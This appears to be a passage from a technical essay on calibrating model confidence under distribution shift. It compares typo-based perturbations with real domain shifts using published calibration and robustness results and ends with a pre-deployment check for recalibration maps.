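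Calibration maps that give several answers the same confidence lose part of the ranking. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning lowered the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, because it reduces all confidences to perhaps ten different values. No threshold can then separate answers in the same bin. Isotonic regression also creates ties, though usually fewer, and it did best on that measure in the same comparison.

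Using different temperatures for different inputs can change how answers rank by confidence, even with two options. In the message example, every answer has the same raw confidence, but with separate temperatures, all the clean messages rank above all the drifted ones. Choosing a temperature for each batch can also change the ranking if the system compares answers from different batches. If the batch method picks the wrong temperature, the new ranking is worse.

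In language models too, confidence can rank answers well without being well calibrated. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found the probability of the model's answer well suited to ranking answers but less effective where users need calibrated numbers. To improve the ranking, Gao and colleagues trained models by applying a proper score to the probabilities they give the answer options after writing out their reasoning. They compared these models with ones trained on rewards for correct answers, after fitting a temperature to each on separate questions. On a ten-option exam, with the best possible threshold, four models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters trained with the proper score could accept 12 to 38 percentage points more of the questions at an error rate of 20 percent than the reward-trained models. On tasks where the model had to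 judge whether a proposed answer was correct, however, this training could improve the ranking while lowering accuracy over all the questions, whereas a temperature never lowers accuracy.

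## Whether artificial perturbations resemble the shifts met in deployment

In the customer-message example, the engineer fitted the pooled temperature on the same kind of drifted messages that arrived later. An engineer who has to make the drift artificially is in a worse position. She fits the map on typos and deleted words, and then users start asking about tax law. The map can still be right, because its only input is the model's scores. The perturbed questions and the new ones therefore have to agree in just one respect:

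$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{raw confidence } p,\ \text{perturbed data}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{raw confidence } p,\ \text{new data}) \quad \text{for every } p.$$

This is the *matching condition*. Among answers with the same raw confidence, the same share must be right in both sets. The inputs can look nothing alike, and even the overall accuracy can differ. (With three or more options, temperature scaling uses all the scores, so the condition has to hold for answers with the same set of scores.)

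### Equal accuracy, different temperatures

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions of each of four kinds, always with a raw confidence of either 0.95 or 0.70.

| Questions | Answers at 0.95 | Answers at 0.70 | Overall accuracy | Best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 900, of which 92% right | 100, of which 64% right | 89% | 1.21 |
| With typos | 400, of which 85% right | 600, of which 60% right | 70% | 1.76 |
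| From a new subject | 900, of which 72% right | 100, of which 52% right | 70% | 3.14 |
| About long documents | 700, of which 85% right | 300, of which 60% right | 78% | 1.72 |

Typos and the new subject lower accuracy by the same amount. With typos, the model assigns lower confidence to many answers, and the answers it still gives at 0.95 are mostly right. On the new subject, its confidence stays the same but it is wrong far more often. The temperature fitted on typos turns 0.95 into 0.84, which is 12 points too high for the new subject. The temperature that suits the new subject turns 0.95 into 0.72, which is 13 points too low for questions with typos. Tuning the severity of the typos until accuracy reached 70 percent would not have revealed this mismatch, because the two accuracies are already equal.

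Long documents look nothing like misspelled questions, and the model is right more often on them. But its accuracy at each level of confidence is the same as with typos, so a recalibration map fitted on typos also works on long documents. The best temperatures for the two sets differ slightly because a single temperature cannot exactly fit both groups of answers in a set, and the best compromise depends on the size of each group. Histogram binning would learn the same map from either set.

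BERT showed something close to the first case. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested each model on a second dataset for the same task, averaging over five training runs. They also searched for the best temperature on each dataset. These are the results for BERT, with ECE in percent.

| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy | Best T | ECE on new data, raw | ECE on new data, old T |
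|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: SNLI → MNLI | 90.0 → 73.5 | 1.20 → 1.41 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Paraphrase: Quora → Twitter | 90.3 → 87.6 | 1.34 → 2.91 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Sentence completion: SWAG → HellaSWAG | 79.4 → 34.5 | 0.99 → 3.61 | 12.6 | 12.8 |

BERT needed a temperature of 1.41 when its accuracy fell 16.5 points between the two inference datasets, but 2.91 when it fell only 2.6 points between the Quora and Twitter paraphrases. The likely reason is that its confidence fell along with its accuracy in the first case and rose in the second. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum when a model is overconfident at every level. If that was true of BERT, its average confidence fell from about 93 to 81 percent between the inference datasets, which matched most of the drop in accuracy before any recalibration. Between the paraphrase datasets it rose from about 93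 to 96 percent.

Desai and Durrett suggest that the size of the shift and the size of T may be closely related. HellaSWAG fits that idea, but Twitter doesn't if the shift is measured by accuracy, because BERT loses only 2.6 points there and its T is 2.91. An engineer who tuned typos to cause the same drop would almost certainly have ended up with a far lower T.

### Which shifts an edit could imitate

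Programs that edit text can reproduce some deployment shifts much better than others. The table is a judgement based on the matching condition, because few of these pairings have been tested experimentally.

| Shift | Example | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | Options in a new order, or a form instead of a sentence | The same change, made on purpose |
| User group | Language learners, or people typing on phones | Typos and sound-based misspellings cover how they write but not what they ask |
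| Long documents | A whole contract instead of one clause | Irrelevant passages add length, but the answer still sits in one place |
| Language | Portuguese instead of English | Machine translation of the validation set; typos do not help |
| Topic | Tax law instead of general knowledge | No edit; only questions from other subjects |
| Time | Events after the model's training ended | No edit; only recent questions |

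Typo-like edits are a good match only for half of the second row. Shifts in topic and time are the hardest to imitate because the questions are worded normally and the model lacks the knowledge to answer them. Whether it then becomes less sure depends on the model, and the typo and new-subject rows in the invented example differ in whether it does. The published calibration tests for language models mostly change the topic or the language. Tests across user groups, over time or on long documents are hard to find.

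### Artificial and human spelling mistakes

Even spelling mistakes are hard to imitate. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared four kinds of artificial error with real ones. The artificial errors swapped two letters, shuffled the middle of a word, shuffled the whole word, or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edit histories and essays by language learners, and substituted them wherever the correctly spelled words appeared in the text. This replaced about 40 percent of the French and German words and about half of the Czech ones.

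They then trained a character-based translation model on text with each kind of error and tested it on the others. The table gives its BLEU scores on text with human errors. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better. The model trained on clean text scored 42.5, 34.8 and 26.0 on clean French, German and Czech.

| Training text | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
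| Clean | 17.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 16.9 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
| Shuffled words and keyboard typos | 18.7 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| Human errors | 36.0 | 34.6 | 21.6 |

Training on artificial errors barely improved performance on human errors. It did help with errors of the same kind, and the French model trained on keyboard typos scored 38.9 on keyboard typos. The result in the last row is probably inflated because the training and test texts drew on the same list of human misspellings, but this doesn't affect the poor results in the middle rows.

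Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural German errors. About a third followed pronunciation, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and another third omitted letters. None of their four kinds of artificial error does either.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), however, reports that training on a mixture of simple random errors recovered between 20 percent (Czech) and 50 percent (German) of the BLEU score lost to human misspellings. On the German text with the most human errors, the score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, while the score on clean text fell by less than one point. The amount of noise may partly explain why these results differ from Belinkov and Bisk's. They altered nearly every word that their rules allowed, while the later experiments that tried one type of error at a time used a rate of 10 percent. But the 2019 training mixture made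 no significant difference on MTNT, a translation test built from Reddit comments, which also contain slang, abbreviations and missing context that random spelling errors don't reproduce.

Both studies measured translation quality after retraining, and neither recorded confidence. Translation quality is a harder test than calibration because a translation model has to learn to handle the human errors, while a calibration map needs only the matching condition. Engineers can still use the studies' collection method. Inserting real misspellings from edit histories into the validation questions takes little more work than inserting random ones, and it covers dropped letters and sound-based spellings without hand-written rules.

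### Artificial and natural changes to photographs

The largest comparison of artificial and natural shifts also uses images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog. The natural ones used unmodified photographs, including a re-collected ImageNet test set, ObjectNet's pictures of objects from odd angles, and neighbouring video frames.

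More accurate classifiers also do better on shifted photographs, so a raw comparison would confuse robustness with general quality. Taori and colleagues therefore drew a line through the 78 ordinary classifiers that predicts accuracy on the shifted photographs from accuracy on the standard test. They define *effective robustness* as the distance above this line:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}),$$

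where $\beta$ is the prediction. If the line predicts 65 percent for a classifier and it gets 67, then $\rho$ is 2 points.

Another 86 classifiers in the collection were trained or designed in ways meant to make them robust. On the natural shifts, most of them lay on the same line as the ordinary classifiers, and robustness to the artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to the natural ones. Training on far more photographs helped more often, but only by 1 to 2 points in the better cases, and one classifier trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

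The exception is instructive. Classifiers trained against tiny, deliberately harmful pixel changes were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points above the line on two sets of video frames, where the task is to give the right answer on every frame of a short, nearly identical sequence. Small artificial changes thus prepared them for small natural ones. (The gain was not free, since the ResNet-50 versions ended up less accurate on the hard frames than ordinary ResNet-50s, by 8.5 points on one set and 0.7 on the other.)

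Taori and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, so their result weakens the argument for perturbed validation sets but doesn't refute it. A classifier's mistakes on blurred images and on objects seen from odd angles can have different causes but similar confidence. The pooled fit improved calibration on ObjectNet and gave mixed results on other natural image sets, roughly as one would expect if corruptions correctly lower confidence but by an arbitrary amount.

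### How calibration transfers between question sets in 2026

Four papers from 2026 fit or train on one set of questions and test language models on another. None uses perturbed text, so they show the size of the natural calibration gap and how much other remedies reduce it. The table gives ECE on the new questions, averaged over the models in each row. The studies define confidence differently, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

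| Old → new questions | Models | Raw | Map fitted on old questions | Trained alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions → four exams | Four of 7–8 billion parameters | 0.171 | 0.170 (temperature) | 0.078 |
| One group of languages → another | Nine reasoning models | 0.135 | 0.081 (isotonic) | 0.076 |
| One maths set → another | Nine reasoning models | 0.101 | 0.140 (isotonic) | 0.095 |
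| One factual question set → another | Six reasoning models | 0.290 | 0.180 (isotonic) | 0.157 |
| Easy → hard school science | Llama3-8B | 0.183 | not reported | 0.093 |
| Easy school science → common sense | Llama3-8B | 0.254 | not reported | 0.125 |
| Maths → GPQA (graduate science) | One of 7 billion parameters | 0.419 | not reported | 0.093 |
| Maths → TriviaQA | The same | 0.276 | not reported | 0.082 |
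| Maths → SimpleQA (obscure facts) | The same | 0.720 | not reported | 0.296 |

The first row averages the four models that Jin and colleagues tested. The borrowed temperature did not improve calibration on average. Their alternative, CALM, fine-tunes the model itself to answer correctly while adjusting a set of temperature-like numbers to spread out its probabilities. It cut the average error by more than half, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on the exams fell from 59.8 to 51.6 percent, and Llama's average over five other benchmarks fell by 5.8 points. A plain temperature fitted on the exam questions themselves had a lower average error, about 0.04, so using labels from the new domain still worked better than fine-tuning on the old one.

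The three rows on reasoning models come from *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. The method asks a model each question twice and records whether the answers agree. It then fits a map, an isotonic regression, from token probability to how often the answers agree, so it needs no correct answers. When the fitting and test questions came from the same maths sets, the map cut the error from 0.102 to 0.045. When it was fitted on one maths set and tested on the other, it raised the error from 0.101 to 0.140. The models were the same, but the relation between token probability and agreement evidently differed between the two sets, so the matching condition failed on a shift that most people would call mild.

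The trained alternative in those rows predicts agreement from the model's internal state instead of its token probability, and it transferred better in all three. Sampling 100 answers to each new question and using their agreement directly worked best, with errors of 0.045 for languages, 0.035 for maths and 0.141 for factual questions. This method doesn't rely on transfer because it fits nothing on old data, but it takes too much computation per question for most uses.

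The fifth and sixth rows are from *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, October 2026). They observe that a model is best calibrated early in training, so they save a copy from that stage and penalise the final model for departing from the copy's probabilities. They test the method on both kinds of drift that matter here, corrupted CIFAR images and changes of question set. It had lower ECE than most rivals on the images and the best average rank on the questions. But they used ResNet-50 for the image test and Llama3-8B for the question test, so the results cannot show whether a model's behaviour under artificial corruption predicts its behaviour under a change of questions. The main tables also leave out temperature scaling.

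Their figures for ordinary fine-tuning give the plainest example of why one map cannot serve several domains. Llama3-8B, fine-tuned on easy science questions, had these results (in percent):

- Easy science: accuracy 92.8, ECE 6.5
- SciQ (another science set): accuracy 92.4, ECE 6.7
- Hard science: accuracy 79.8, ECE 18.3
- CommonsenseQA: accuracy 72.1, ECE 25.4

Accuracy plus ECE lies between 97 and 99.4 on all four datasets, so the model's average confidence was probably about 97 to 99 percent on each. Yet its accuracy was 92 percent on SciQ and 72 percent on CommonsenseQA. A temperature that suits SciQ would leave the model about 20 points overconfident on CommonsenseQA, and choosing a temperature from the new batch's average confidence would hardly help, because that average is nearly the same on both datasets.

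The last three rows are from Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*. They use reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. The reward for the first estimate depends on how often the model solves that problem over several attempts, and the reward for the second depends on whether its answer is right. Training used only maths problems with numerical answers. On held-out maths, the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE was 0.028, against 0.208 before calibration training. Finlay and colleagues picked the checkpoint on the same held-out problems, so that figure is somewhat optimistic, but they made no further selection for the other question sets. The error on those sets was three to ten times as large, though still far below its level before calibration training. A 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.025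 on GPQA, 0.111 on TriviaQA and 0.399 on SimpleQA.

Temperature scaling cannot fully correct the overconfidence seen on SimpleQA, whatever validation data is used to fit it. The 7-billion-parameter model got 5 percent of those questions right, while its average stated confidence before calibration training was probably about 0.77. A temperature can move a stated confidence towards 0.5 but never past it, so an answer stated at 0.9 stays above 0.5, at least 45 points above the accuracy. Platt scaling can go lower because it adds a constant. It is therefore the better choice for free-form answers when questions this hard are expected, and the data used to fit it should include some perturbed or unfamiliar questions on which the model is usually wrong.

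Correcting calibration during training is an older idea. In *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021) trained a single RoBERTa classifier to imitate the probabilities of several temperature-scaled ones, and reported out-of-domain calibration competitive with methods that need more computation. Desai and Durrett used label smoothing, which trains a model towards a target of 0.9 instead of 1 for the right answer. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 11.9 to 2.1 percent on HellaSWAG but raised it from 1.8 to 8.8 percent on the original dataset, the same trade-off as with a pooled fit. Later results outside multiple choice were worse. When Jin and colleagues trained models with label smoothing on PopQA and tested their free-form answers on TriviaQA, average error rose from 0.085 to 0.646, compared with 0.067 for CALM.

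These remedies require access to the model's weights, or at least to its internal states or many samples. People who use a model through a paid service can often adjust only the recalibration map, and they can test for themselves whether perturbed data would improve it.

### A check to run before deployment

The check needs a few hundred labelled questions from one real domain other than that of the ordinary validation set. It doesn't have to be the domain users will ask about. The questions can come from an old project or a public dataset, as long as they are real and unedited.

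1. Follow the recipe for multiple-choice questions, which gives a clean map, a pooled map and some kinds of edit reserved for testing.
2. Run the model on the reserved edits and on the real domain, and record raw confidence and correctness.
3. Sort the answers from all three sources (pool, reserved edits, real domain) into the same bands of raw confidence, and compare accuracy band by band.
4. Compare the log loss of both maps on the real domain with that of a third map fitted on half of the domain's own labels and tested on the other half. That third figure is roughly the best a map of this kind could do.

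Suppose step 3 gives these accuracies, again invented:

| Raw confidence | Pool | Reserved edits | Real domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.85 (600 answers) | 0.84 | 0.73 (300 answers) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.66 (300 answers) | 0.68 | 0.61 (120 answers) |

The pool matches the reserved edits, so the map generalises from some edits to others, but the pool does not match the real domain. Someone who had tested only on reserved edits would have missed this and concluded that the map was ready. In the top band the gap is 12 points with a standard error of about 3, which is too large to be chance. In the lower band the gap is 5 points with a standard error of about 5, which is inconclusive. The true standard errors are somewhat larger because edited copies of one question are not independent.

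Wide bands can mislead because confidence can differ within a band. If the pool's answers cluster at 0.92 and the real domain's at 0.99, a comparison within the band from 0.9 to 1.0 is not at matched confidence. With enough data, the engineer can split the band. Otherwise she can fit Platt scaling to the pool and the real domain together and add one constant that applies only to answers from the real domain. A constant near zero means the matching condition holds on average. In the top band of the example, the constant would be about −0.74, the difference between the log-odds of 0.73 and 0.85.

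If accuracy at a given confidence is lower in the real domain than in the pool, the recalibration map is too mild, and heavier edits or a larger share of them would help. If accuracy is higher in the real domain, the pool is too harsh, and the map makes the model underconfident there.

One real domain is a small sample. The best temperatures for BERT in the three new domains were 1.41, 2.91 and 3.61, so a check against any one of them would have been a poor guide to the others. With five labelled subjects, the engineer can leave out each in turn and see how much the best temperature varies. A single map is reasonable if the five need temperatures between 1.3 and 1.6, but if they range from 1.2 to 3.5, no single temperature will suit them all, however the edits are designed.

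### When no data from the new domain exist

Perturbation can still help with shifts other than spelling. An engineer without target data is choosing between a recalibration map fitted on clean data and a softer one fitted on perturbed data, and the softer one can be better even when the perturbations match the shift badly. In the invented example, the temperature fitted on clean data has an ECE of 0.19 on the new subject. The temperature fitted on typos has an ECE of 0.12, more than a third lower, even though the typos don't resemble the new subject in any useful way.

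Typos help there because they push confidence in the right direction, which is quite consistent across the published results. In all six of Desai and Durrett's comparisons, the best temperature was higher in the new domain than in the old one, but the size of the increase varied. A fixed temperature of 2 would have been too high for both models on MNLI and too low for both on Twitter and HellaSWAG. The exception to this increase is a new domain that is easier than the old one, as in Fedorova and colleagues' move from PopQA to MMLU.

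Adding typos to the calibration data also does little to soften the confidence of recent models. Yu and colleagues found nearly the same temperature on clean and lightly misspelled questions, so calibrating on the misspelled ones gives almost the same map as calibrating on clean ones, and almost no protection against a change of subject. Heavier typos would soften confidence more but would be less like anything users write.

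Where labels exist, as they do for many public exams, real questions from other subjects are probably better for the pool than perturbed ones. In their typed-decision study, Khan and Misri similarly fitted temperatures on six question sets and applied them to a seventh, which helped on average. Perturbations can then be limited to changes that the engineer can name and reproduce, such as a new prompt layout, real misspellings or padding around the question. They are also the only option when the validation set covers a single subject and nobody has labels for any other.

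An engineer need not use the calibration map fitted to perturbed data for long. Once the system is running, a person can mark the model's answers to a few dozen real questions, and the engineer can refit the temperature on them. Afrin and Shihab found this safer than reusing a temperature fitted on other data.
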